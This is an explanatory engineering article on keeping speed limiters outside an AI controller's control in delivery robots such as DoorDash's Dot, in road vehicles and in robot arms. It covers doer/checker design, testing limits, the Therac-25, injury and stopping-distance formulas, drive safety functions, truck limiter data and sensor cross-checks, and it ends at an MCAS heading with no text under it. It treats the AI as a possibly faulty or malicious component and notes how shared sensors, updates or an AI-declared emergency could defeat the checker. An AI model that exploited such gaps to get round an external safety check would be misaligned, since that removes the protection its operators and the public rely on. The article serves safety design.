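# Keeping speed limiters outside an AI's control in vehicles and robots

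## Why put a speed limit outside the AI

A speed limiter is a device that stops a machine from going faster than a set value. Engineers have long fitted limiters to engines, turbines, elevators and trucks, mostly to guard against mechanical faults or human drivers. Ensuring a safe speed is harder when an AI drives the vehicle or robot. The AI's behavior comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote, and nobody can yet show by testing or inspection alone that it will always keep to a safe speed. One answer is to place a small, separately built component between the AI and the motors and brakes to hold the machine under a set speed whatever the AI commands.

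Such a component would suit Dot, DoorDash's driverless delivery robot. In November 2026 DoorDash was piloting it in the rain and snow of Salt Lake City. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026), Dot weighs 350 pounds, has a top speed of about 20 mph and keeps mostly to bike lanes, though it can also use sidewalks, driveways and streets. In *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce*, Tang and Rege (2025), two of the executives behind Dot, cite its low weight as a reason to think it safer for other road users than a car. Speed matters even more than weight, because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed. Dot carries about 6,300 joules at 20 mph and would carry four times that at 40 mph.

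US vehicle law also uses top speed to decide which safety standards apply. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), a decision by the federal road safety agency, gives the definition of a low-speed vehicle as a light four-wheeled vehicle that can reach more than 20 mph, but no more than 25 mph, within a mile. Such vehicles do not have to meet most of the safety standards that apply to cars. The decision concerned the R2X, a driverless delivery vehicle made by Nuro. At the time, the agency had no standard for how well driving software drives.

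### From the AI to the wheels

DoorDash's *Meet Dot* mentions a "redundant, fail-safe architecture" without saying what holds the robot to its top speed. In a generic vehicle with a separate limiter, cameras and other sensors feed the AI controller, the learned software that decides how the vehicle moves. Many times a second, the AI controller sends a request, such as for enough motor torque to reach 24 mph. The request goes first to the limiter, which also receives the vehicle's measured speed, and then to the electronics that drive the motor.

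The limiter uses two speeds. The cap is the highest speed the vehicle may ever reach, 20 mph in this example. The trip point is the measured speed at which the limiter acts. It is somewhat lower, perhaps 19 mph, because motors and brakes take time to respond. Below the trip point, the limiter passes every request from the AI controller through unchanged. At the trip point, it cuts the motor's power or applies the brakes, whatever the controller requests. Engineers call the result, either motor power off or a controlled stop, the safe state. A well-designed limiter also puts the vehicle into that state when the limiter itself breaks.

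An engineer could try to limit a vehicle's speed through training alone. DoorDash trains Dot's driving software by behavior cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded driving, and by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The training data could contain only slow driving, and the rewards could penalize speed. But the vehicle could still speed without any part breaking, either because the network produces a bad output in a scene unlike its training data or because retraining to fix another fault changes its behavior.

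A speed setting inside the AI's own software is sturdier. One line of ordinary code can replace any requested speed above 20 mph with 20, so the network's bad output does no harm as long as the line runs, holds the right value and sits on every path to the motor. But the setting shares a computer, and usually a speed estimate, with the software it restrains, so a single fault can defeat it. The software might estimate 12 mph when the true speed is 24, an update might reset the value, or a crash might leave the last torque request in effect. Nuro's president, Ferguson (2018), promised in *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* that "built-in operational limitations" would keep the R2X from breaking speed limits. That phrase could describe either a line of code or separate hardware.

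With a separate limiter, the vehicle exceeds its speed cap only if the AI controller commands too much speed while the limiter is broken. Suppose the controller does this once in 1,000 hours, and the limiter is broken without anyone noticing for one hour in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the vehicle exceeds its cap about once in 10 million hours. But a faulty speed sensor that both components rely on, or a faulty update that reaches both, can disable them together. Engineers call such an event a common cause, and where one exists, the estimate from multiplying the two rates is of little use.

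Safety engineers call this arrangement doer/checker, in which one component acts and a second, more trustworthy one blocks its unsafe actions. Here the AI controller is the doer and the limiter is the checker. Engineers use the arrangement partly to save money. Safety standards assign each component an integrity level, which sets how rigorously it must be built and how rarely it may fail dangerously, and high levels require expensive analysis and testing. With doer/checker, engineers can build the small checker to a high level and the large doer to a lower one. This saving applies only to hazards that the checker covers, and only if the doer cannot overrule it. A demanding way to test whether a design meets these conditions is to assume that the doer is malicious and knows the full design.

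### What testing can and cannot show

The obvious alternative is to test the AI controller until its record speaks for it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, worked out how much driving that would take. If a car has a probability R of getting through any one mile without a failure, its chance of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ. A clean run of n miles therefore supports a reliability of R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives

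n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive. Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one is enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

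The figures in years date from 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A fleet of thousands covers the required distance much sooner, but the distance stays the same, and each retraining produces a somewhat different driver, so the earlier miles are weaker evidence of how it drives. The same formula applies to speeding. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI controller breaks its speed cap no more than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a breach, which is nearly three and a half years for 100 robots running around the clock.

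Steven Shladover, an engineer who spent decades researching automated driving, argued in the Scientific American opinion article *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that driving software cannot rely on machine learning alone and needs explicit algorithmic guardrails. He noted that a fatal crash happens about once in 3.6 million hours of driving in the United States, and that complex software rarely runs that long between serious failures.

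Inspecting a trained network does not make up for the limits of testing it. In ordinary safety work, engineers write down what a component must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design, and test that part. A trained network has no comparable parts to trace because its behavior comes from millions of numerical weights. Engineers generally learn how it handles a new input by running it.

A limiter's specification, by contrast, can be one sentence long: if the measured speed reaches the trip point, remove motor power and brake. A 12-bit speed reading, for example, has 4,096 possible values, and a test bench can try every one. Dot's software takes in data from eight external cameras, four radars and three laser scanners, and no bench could try every combination. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that when systems were mostly electromechanical,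 engineers could test them almost exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them. A limiter with one rule makes that kind of testing possible again for one property, speed. Physical faults remain, such as a worn sensor or a relay with its contacts welded shut, but engineers know these well and can list them.

Leveson also observed that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A limiter that works perfectly is still dangerous if its cap is wrong. But a reviewer can read a one-sentence requirement and dispute it, which no one can do with an AI's weights.

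### Governors, overspeed trips and the Therac-25

Separate speed protection is much older than computers. Millers used centrifugal governors in windmills from the seventeenth century, and James Watt later fitted them to his rotative steam engines. Watt's engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. This kind of governor works all the time, and the engine needs it to run properly.

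Governors fail, so engineers added a second device, the overspeed trip, which does nothing until the speed passes a set point. On a steam turbine, a spring holds a small weight in the spinning shaft. At the trip speed, the weight moves outward against the spring and strikes a lever within about 15 milliseconds. This drains oil pressure from the trip line, which closes the steam valves. Electronic versions count the passing teeth of a gear and typically take about 40 milliseconds to send the signal. The mechanical kind can stick or trip at inconsistent speeds, so even this simple device needs regular testing. In an AI-driven vehicle, the AI controller replaces the governor, and the limiter does the job of the overspeed trip.

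Computers made it tempting to leave such devices out. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated tumors with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had a computer only for convenience, and its hardware could work alone. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating in a dangerous configuration. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts that AECL gave much of this work to the Therac-25's software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded leftover programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification for the number.

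Hospitals and clinics installed eleven of AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died or suffered serious injury. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks and left software out of the calculation. Multiplying failure probabilities this way makes any separate limiter look excellent on paper. Two more overdoses followed in Tyler, Texas, where investigators found a software error. A different software error then caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington.

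The Therac-20 had the same software error that was implicated in the Tyler deaths. Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. Accidents rarely provide a comparison this close to a controlled one. Both machines had the error, but injuries occurred only on the one whose makers had removed the hardware protection. The machines differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the interlocks made the difference, but it is clear how they could stop a software error from injuring a patient.

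In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, defective and demanded a hardware interlock to keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position. The manufacturer, AECL, also added a circuit that limits the dose by stopping the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* summarizes the final safety review, which called for ten hardware changes, the most significant being interlocks. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain all the software errors had been found, but was confident that the added protections would prevent catastrophe. The same reasoning supports putting a speed limiter outside the AI, because its protection does not depend on finding every error in the AI.

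Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and should never make software solely responsible for safety. They warned just as firmly against blaming the deaths on one bug. AECL also reused old code, documented little and responded slowly to reports of injury, and an interlock does not fix those problems. Thirty years later, Leveson found that the central mistake was still common. In aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, software often replaces hardware backups or controls the ones that remain.

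### One property and no others

A separate limiter gives strong assurance only about speed. With a working cap of 20 mph, Dot could still run a red light at 12 mph or swerve into a cyclist. It could also drive too fast for its surroundings. DoorDash's 2026 slides for Kentucky legislators describe rules that limit delivery robots to 10 mph near pedestrians and 20 mph elsewhere. A limiter with a single 20 mph cap would let the robot pass a child on the sidewalk at twice the limit for driving near pedestrians. Systems that check whole maneuvers can catch more of these errors, but they are more complex.

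DoorDash would therefore still have to show by other means that the AI controller drives well, and the cap does not reduce the number of test miles needed to show it. The cap does limit the consequences of a mistake, because if the AI controller steers Dot into someone, the 350-pound machine will be moving at 20 mph or less.

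## Setting the cap, the trip point and the response

An engineer can derive a speed cap from injury data or from stopping distance. Injury data give the speed above which a collision is too dangerous, assuming the AI controller never notices the person and the vehicle hits them without braking. Stopping distance gives the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop before reaching the person, assuming the controller notices them and brakes. The cap should be the lower of the two speeds.

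### How hard a collision may be

Slowing Dot from 20 to 15 mph cuts its kinetic energy (½mv², for mass m and speed v) from 6,300 joules to about 3,600. Researchers estimate injury from crash records rather than from kinetic energy, because most of a vehicle's energy never reaches the person it hits.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analyzed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or older. Severe crashes are more likely to end up in such databases, so the two researchers reweighted the cases to match national injury statistics. They then fitted a curve for each level of injury. For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle, the chance of a serious or fatal injury is

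p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(v − 42.8))),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put the results in everyday terms in IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). A pedestrian hit at 20 mph has a 1% chance of dying and an 18% chance of serious injury. At 35 mph the figures are 19% and 67%, and at 50 mph the chance of death exceeds 80%.

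Road safety researchers often count an impact speed as safe if the risk of serious injury is 10% or less. In these data, the risk reaches 10% at about 15 mph (24 km/h), so a 20 mph cap is too high by this benchmark for a car among pedestrians. Kentucky's rules limit delivery robots to 10 mph near pedestrians, and the formula gives a risk of about 5% at that speed.

These curves are less precise than they look. Monfort and Mueller estimate that 10% of pedestrians die when hit at 50 km/h, and they cite German research that puts the speed at 56 km/h. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013), an older American study of crashes from 1994 to 1998, puts it at 39 km/h. Differences between vehicles explain part of the spread. As impact speed rises from 15 to 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91%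 for a median pickup. Near 15 mph the height of the front end hardly matters, so the data are more dependable for low caps than for high ones.

Nobody in the sample was hit by a delivery robot. According to IIHS, a vehicle's weight makes little difference in these crashes because even a small car vastly outweighs a person. Dot weighs only about twice as much as an adult. If vehicle and pedestrian moved off together after the impact, an 1,800 kg car would bring a 75 kg adult to 96% of the car's original speed, while Dot would bring the same adult to 68% of its own. By this rough measure, being hit by Dot at 20 mph is like being hit by a car at 14 mph for that adult, and at between 17 and 18 mph for a 25 kg child. Dot's low weight therefore helps least with small children, whom the study left out. The measure ignores the robot's shape and the person's fall onto the pavement, so crash tests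 are still needed.

### How soon the vehicle can stop

When an obstacle comes into view, the vehicle first travels on at full speed while its software and brakes respond, and then it slows. The total distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and b the deceleration. Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within a clear distance d:

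v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd).

With 10 m of clear view, a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², this comes to −2 + √84, or about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h, 16 mph). The result depends heavily on the conditions:

| Clear view | Delay | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 26 km/h |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 21 km/h |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (same brakes, 10% downhill slope) | 23 km/h |
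| 10 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 39 km/h |

The clear view is the distance at which the AI controller reliably detects a person. It can be much shorter than the sensors' range, because a parked van may hide a child until the last few meters.

A vehicle going faster than the formula allows will hit the obstacle, but at a reduced speed. With the values in the first row, a robot going 20 mph travels 4.5 m before its brakes take hold and hits at about 13 mph. At 30 mph, it travels 6.7 m before braking and hits at nearly 28 mph. Braking therefore makes up for a cap that is slightly too high, but does little if the cap is far too high.

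In the example, the two methods give similar speeds, 24 km/h from the injury benchmark for cars and 26 km/h from stopping distance. The injury figure is more trustworthy in a design that treats the AI controller as unreliable, because it doesn't depend on the controller detecting anything. A fixed cap also has to suit the worst conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Otherwise, only the AI controller can slow the vehicle for snow and blind corners. Some limiters change their limit with the road, but they need more information.

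### From the cap to the trip point

How far the trip point must lie below the cap depends mainly on the overshoot, the speed the vehicle gains before the limiter's action takes effect. The overshoot is the acceleration multiplied by the total delay. At 2 m/s² and 0.2 s it is 0.4 m/s, or 1.4 km/h. The speed sensor may also read low, so the trip point has to be

trip point = cap − (acceleration × total delay) − sensor error.

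For a cap of 20 mph (32.2 km/h) and a sensor that may be wrong by 2%, the formula gives a trip point of 32.2 − 1.4 − 0.6 = 30.1 km/h, or 18.7 mph, after rounding. The formula should use the motor's maximum acceleration, because a faulty AI controller may be commanding full torque when the limiter acts. A 10% downhill slope adds about 1 m/s², raising the overshoot to 2.1 km/h.

Separation can lengthen the delay. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns in its guide to safe drive controls that with very fast motors an external monitor may shut the motor off too late to avoid the hazard. Monitoring built into the motor's electronics responds much sooner. A road vehicle can tolerate some extra delay, since it gains only another 1.4 km/h in another 0.2 s. A robot arm often can't, because a tool accelerating at 10 m/s² gains 2 m/s in that time, which is more than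 the top speed allowed for many arms near people.

The AI controller also needs a target speed somewhat below the trip point, or ordinary variations in speed will keep triggering the limiter. Industrial drives have similar layers. One drive manual on ManualsLib lists a speed limit, a higher trip limit, and a limit halfway between them at which monitoring starts.

### What happens on a hill

All of this assumes that the vehicle stops accelerating once the limiter acts, but on a 10% downhill slope it keeps accelerating after the limiter cuts the motor's power. Gravity accelerates the vehicle at about 1 m/s², and rolling resistance and air drag might cancel 0.4 m/s² of that. A robot whose limiter cuts power at 18.7 mph would pass its 20 mph cap about one second later and reach 25 mph within five seconds.

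Truck limiters act on the engine. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Department of Transportation, notes that a limited truck can still exceed its set speed on a downgrade. A truck driver can brake when this happens, but in a driverless vehicle the braking would fall to the AI controller, the component the limiter is there to guard against.

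The limiter in a vehicle used on hilly ground needs its own way to apply the brakes. Electric vehicles often slow down by running the motor as a generator, but a limiter that has removed all torque from the motor has removed this braking too. Friction brakes that the limiter can operate without the motor avoid the problem.

### Choosing the response

Engineers have four basic responses to choose from.

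| Response | What the machine does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the command | Drives on at or below the limit | Fails if the motor electronics ignore the clipped command |
| Cut drive torque | Coasts | Gains speed downhill; a raised robot arm may drop |
| Brake to below the cap | Slows, then drives on | A faulty AI controller may trigger it again and again |
| Stop fully | Halts and waits for a restart | May leave the machine in the way of traffic |

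Clipping is the gentlest response and is usually enough. But it controls only the command the limiter passes on, so it can't correct a fault in the motor electronics. A sturdier design combines the responses in stages. It cuts the torque at the trip point and applies the brakes if the speed keeps rising. It brings the vehicle to a full stop if the speed doesn't fall as it should, or if the AI controller has triggered the limiter several times in a few minutes.

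Designers need to decide separately how the limiter responds to excess speed and how it responds to a fault of its own. DGUV makes this distinction for electric drives and adds that, after a fault, parts of the drive may no longer work. A limiter that has lost its speed signal, for example, cannot brake to just below the cap. Stopping is usually the only safe choice. The stop also has to work without the failed part, so designers favor brakes that spring closed when they lose power.

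### The standard functions for electric drives

Makers of industrial motor drives offer several of these responses as standard functions. IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (IEC 61800-5-2, 2016) covers safety functions up to integrity level 3 on a four-level scale. According to the definitions DGUV quotes from it, safe torque off (STO) "prevents force-producing power from being provided to the motor," and safely-limited speed (SLS) "prevents the motor from exceeding the specified speed limit."

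The wording for SLS slightly overstates what the function does. According to DGUV, the drive monitors the speed and safely stops the motor after detecting that it has passed the limit. The overshoot calculation therefore still applies, and the engineer has to set the SLS limit below the speed that must not be exceeded. Operators can switch SLS on for particular tasks, such as cleaning a machine. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes a variant, safe maximum speed, that protects continuously. This variant is the closest match to a vehicle's cap.

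STO is the simplest way to end the motion. A motor of this kind turns only when the electronics switch its current in a complex pattern, and STO blocks that pattern. GAMBICA's *Variable Speed Drives And the Functional Safety Of Machinery* (2019), a guide from a UK trade body, notes that a single failed power transistor cannot produce torque while STO is active. However, GAMBICA warns that the motor then coasts, possibly for an unacceptably long time, and that a load under gravity may need a separate brake.

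A function called safe stop 1, or SS1, brakes the motor first and then applies STO. The SS1-t version signals the motor to slow and removes the torque after a fixed time. Nothing checks the braking in between, and DGUV notes that in the worst case a faulty drive could speed up until the time runs out. The SS1-r version monitors the rate of slowing and removes the torque as soon as the braking goes wrong. DGUV considers SS1-r essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if it runs out of balance. A limiter that relies on the AI-driven vehicle's ordinary motor electronics to brake should also check that the speed is actually falling.

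For machines with external loads, the standard also defines safe brake control, a reliable output signal that operates an external brake. Together with STO, it covers the downhill case.

The standard leaves the buyer to decide which functions a machine needs. It also excludes cybersecurity and the validity of commands sent to the drive, so it doesn't cover an AI controller that sends the drive a wrong speed limit. It may not cover road vehicles either, because IEC excludes traction and electric-vehicle drives from the companion standard on electrical safety. Makers of a delivery robot can use the functions as a model, but they can't assume that the standard applies to them. The 2016 edition was still in force in 2026, when an amendment, CENELEC's *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026* (2026), was still a draft.

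### Robots near people

DGUV states that there is no universal safe speed for machinery and refers designers to the standards for each type of machine. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. It uses speed limits near people in three ways.

When a technician works inside the guarded area to teach the robot a movement, the tool may travel at no more than 250 mm/s. The technician also holds an enabling switch that stops the robot when released. The low speed gives the person time to notice a wrong movement and step back, so the limit is based more on human reactions than on the force of a blow. DGUV explains that European machinery law similarly allows a machine to run with its guards open only under conditions of reduced risk, such as limited speed.

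In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the robot and a person, and the robot's speed is limited so that it can stop before the two meet. The stopping-distance formula applies again, but now both the robot and the person are moving. Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot's tool moves toward the person at 1 m/s. If the robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, the person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The tool covers 0.1 m before it begins to slow and perhaps 0.15 m while stopping. The robot must therefore begin its stop when they are at least 0.89 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error and for an outstretched arm.

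Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it mild. Engineers treat the body as a spring of stiffness k and require the energy of the impact to stay below the energy the spring can absorb at the highest permitted force F. That gives

½μv² = F²/(2k), and so v = F/√(μk),

where μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part: 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body). With F = 280 N, k = 25,000 N/m and μ = 8 kg, the highest speed is about 0.63 m/s. A heavier arm or a more sensitive part of the body lowers it.

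These rules are for industrial robots and workplaces, where the employer can train the people nearby. A robot on a sidewalk meets untrained people, including children. Its designers can still use the calculations, but need more conservative values.

### When slowing down is the danger

The most serious objection to limiters is that going slower is sometimes more dangerous. McDermid (2019), in *Five things to consider before speed limiters are added to cars*, gives several examples. A driver halfway through overtaking may need extra speed to finish. A car that brakes for a lower limit may have a heavy truck close behind it. A driver may want to accelerate past an obstacle while the limiter is slowing the car. Opponents of truck limiters also argue that a limited truck cannot speed up to merge and that it travels at a different speed from the traffic around it.

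A speed cap can make overtaking take longer. A truck limited to 65 mph gains 1.3 m every second on a truck doing 62 and needs about 37 seconds to gain 50 m. At 70 mph it would need 14. An AI-driven vehicle can avoid much of this problem by planning. If its controller takes the cap into account, it can choose not to overtake when the cap leaves too little margin. The cap also does not stop a vehicle at 12 mph from accelerating to 20. If conditions change after the vehicle has started to overtake, it can often brake and drop back, though not always.

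McDermid concludes that an automated vehicle should plan to stay within the limits but be free to exceed them when that minimizes risk. This is reasonable for a speed limit inside the AI controller. But it defeats much of the purpose of a separate limiter, because in a driverless vehicle the AI controller would decide when exceeding the limit is safer. If it misjudges a scene and speeds as a result, the same misjudgment could also lead it to declare an emergency. McDermid does not estimate how often extra speed prevents a crash, so it is hard to say how much safety the exception would add.

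A compromise is to set the cap above the speeds the AI controller normally uses, say 30 mph for a vehicle that should travel at 25. This leaves room to accelerate out of trouble and still rules out gross speeding. But in the IIHS figures, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury if hit rises from 32% at 25 mph to 50% at 30.

A full stop in the wrong place is a harder problem. Suppose a limiter halts a car in a motorway lane after an internal fault. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 185 m to stop. Around a bend or in fog, the driver will not see the car from that far away. A better safe state for such a vehicle is to keep moving slowly until it can pull over, but that requires a backup controller that can steer, which is much more complex than a simple limiter. A sidewalk robot can usually stop where it is, except on a street crossing or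 a railroad track. The right response therefore depends on where the machine operates, and its designers need to settle on one before they choose the hardware.

### What fixed caps have achieved on trucks

Trucks provide the best evidence on fixed caps in traffic. Hanowski and colleagues compared fleets with and without active limiters, using the fleets' own crash records for 2007 to 2009. The data covered 20 fleets, 138,075 truck-years and 15,866 crashes. The limiters were set to 60 mph or more.

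Reviewers who did not know which fleets had limiters judged that a limiter might have prevented about 15% of the crashes or made them less severe. These were mainly high-speed crashes on highways with a posted limit of at least 60 mph, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead. The researchers then modeled the crash counts with a separate baseline for each fleet. Fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many of these crashes per truck as fleets with them. The 95% confidence interval was 1.07 to 3.49, so the benefit could be anything from slight to very large.

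Total crash rates did not differ significantly, averaging 11.2 per 100 trucks a year in fleets with limiters and 9.1 in fleets without. Hanowski and colleagues argue that this supports their finding, because if careful companies were simply more likely to fit limiters, those companies should have had fewer crashes of every kind. The argument has some force, but the study still did not show a drop in total crashes.

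The study also can't settle whether limiters cause other crashes, such as cars running into slow trucks. Subtracting the limiter-relevant crashes from the fleet averages leaves 9.6 other crashes per 100 trucks a year with limiters and 6.2 without. Pooling all the trucks, which gives large fleets more weight, reverses the order, with 9.6 for trucks with limiters and 11.4 for those without. The fleets chose whether to use limiters, and the researchers had no mileage figures, so trucks in one group may have driven farther.

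British data also suggest that limiters reduce crashes, though the comparison is less well controlled. According to a review from the National Academies Press, the crash involvement rate of speed-limited heavy trucks fell by 26% between 1993, when the United Kingdom made limiters compulsory, and 2005. The British authorities acknowledged that other factors may have contributed.

When US agencies proposed to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles, the OOIDA Foundation's *Review of NHTSA and FMCSA Speed Limiter NPRM* (2022) objected that they lacked data on how fast the trucks in their analysis had been going and did not know how many already had limiters. The foundation belongs to an association of truck owner-operators, who have a stake in the outcome. But both gaps are real, because without this information nobody can tell how many crashes a cap would have affected.

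A fixed cap probably reduces the high-speed crashes it targets, but the size of the benefit for AI-driven vehicles is uncertain. Many truck drivers would go faster if they could, so the limiter restrains them every day. A well-behaved AI controller would rarely reach its cap, so the limiter would help mainly on the few occasions when the controller failed.

### A legal cap that doubled

Regulators have also set a fixed speed cap for automated driving. In June 2020 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed and the driver need not watch the road. Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* describes it as the first binding international regulation for this level of automation. The regulation capped the system at 60 km/h, roughly the speed of a motorway traffic jam.

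Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h in September 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the negotiations, lists China, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom among the countries that were rather supportive. The forum adopted the change in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. The new cap applies to cars and light-duty vehicles on motorways, according to *New automated driving speed limit paves the way for heavy-duty vehicles* (2022), from IRU, the road transport industry's international association.

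The change multiplied a car's kinetic energy at the cap by 4.7. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 36 m to about 150 m, so the sensors have to detect a stopped vehicle reliably from about four times as far away. The forum kept the restriction to roads with a physical divider and without pedestrians or cyclists, which excludes the people the injury curves describe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the same amendment added provisions for lane changes and minimal-risk maneuvers, in which the car brings itself to a safer condition when it cannot continue. These additions suit the higher speed because stopping in the lane is far more dangerous in traffic moving at 130 km/h than in a jam.

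In June 2026 the forum went further and approved rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists as Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and show that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human.

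## Choosing where the limiter gets the speed and the limit

A limiter compares the machine's speed with its speed limit. A fixed limit is stored as a constant, so the limiter needs only a speed sensor. If the limit changes with the road, the limiter also needs a second input for the current limit, which is much harder to get right. An error in either input can defeat an otherwise working limiter.

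### Measuring the speed

The usual speed sensor on a road vehicle counts the teeth of a ring that turns with the wheel. With 48 teeth on a wheel 1.5 m around, a tooth passes the sensor every 31 mm of travel, which is 286 teeth a second at 20 mph. In 50 ms, a limiter counts about 14 teeth, so miscounting by one gives an error of 7%. Counting for 200 ms brings the error under 2% but uses up the whole delay allowed in the earlier trip-point example. Designers therefore often time the gap between teeth instead.

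The direction of an error in the speed reading matters as much as its size, because a low reading lets the vehicle exceed its cap, while a high reading makes the limiter act early, which is usually just a nuisance. A wheel-speed sensor reads high when the wheel spins under power. It also reads high when the tire is worn, because a smaller wheel turns more often over the same distance. It reads low with a larger replacement tire, and it reads zero when the wheel locks, even if the vehicle is sliding at 20 mph. Putting the sensor on an undriven wheel avoids the error from spinning under power but not the error from locking.

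A motor encoder measures the rotation of the motor shaft, often in thousands of steps per turn, so it responds quickly. But it measures the vehicle's speed only while the motor is connected to the wheels and the wheels grip the road. If a belt or gear breaks on a hill, the motor can stop while the vehicle speeds downhill.

Encoders suit robot arms better than vehicles, because wheels can slip on the road. The limiter still has to calculate the tool's speed, and for that it needs the angle of every joint as well as its speed. An arm turning at 0.3 radians per second moves its tool at 360 mm/s when it is straight and 1.2 m long, but at 180 mm/s when it is folded to half that reach. Only the slower speed is within the 250 mm/s allowed for teaching.

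Radar pointed at the ground measures speed without touching it. The reflected signal shifts in frequency by

f = 2v cos θ / λ,

where θ is the angle between the beam and the direction of travel and λ is the wavelength. With a 12.5 mm wavelength and a 45° beam, 20 mph gives a shift of about 1,010 Hz. Wheel slip has no effect on it. However, if the vehicle pitches by one degree under braking, the reading changes by about 1.7%, and snow or standing water can weaken or distort the reflection.

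A satellite receiver is also unaffected by wheel slip, and under open sky it can measure speed to within a fraction of a kilometer per hour. It loses the signal in tunnels and garages, and reflections from tall buildings can corrupt the signal. People can also jam or spoof it. Many receivers update slowly. If a receiver takes one reading a second, a vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² gains 4.5 mph between readings, so satellite speed works better as a check on another sensor than as the limiter's only source.

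### Checking one sensor against another

In a plausibility check, the limiter compares two readings that should agree. It might compare the speed of an undriven wheel with that from a ground radar, and stop the vehicle if they differ by more than 5% for 0.3 s. The tolerance has to cover differences that occur in normal driving. In a turn of 5 m radius, the outer wheels of a robot 0.8 m wide travel 17% farther than the inner ones, so a limiter that compared left and right wheels without correcting for the turn would stop the robot at many corners.

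The tolerance also lets small faults go undetected. If the limiter acted on one sensor and used the other only as a check, the first could read 5% low indefinitely. The trip point in the earlier example would then have to drop from 18.7 to 18.1 mph. The limiter can avoid this by acting on the higher of the two readings, unless both are low.

Two sensors of different kinds are better than two of the same kind, because two wheel sensors can both give wrong readings when the wheels slip on ice. With two sensors, the limiter can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong. A third sensor costs more but allows a majority vote. The limiter can also check, without another sensor, whether a change in speed is physically possible. A reading that falls from 30 km/h to zero in 0.1 s implies braking at 83 m/s², about ten times what tires can manage, so the sensor or its cable has almost certainly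 failed.

None of this helps much if the AI controller uses the same sensors as the limiter. A single low reading from a shared sensor makes the AI controller speed and prevents the limiter from detecting it, whereas with separate sensors, a low reading in either component does no harm while the other still works. The vehicle will therefore exceed its cap at least as often as the shared sensor fails in this way. A shared cable or power supply creates the same problem.

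### MCAS and the single angle sensor

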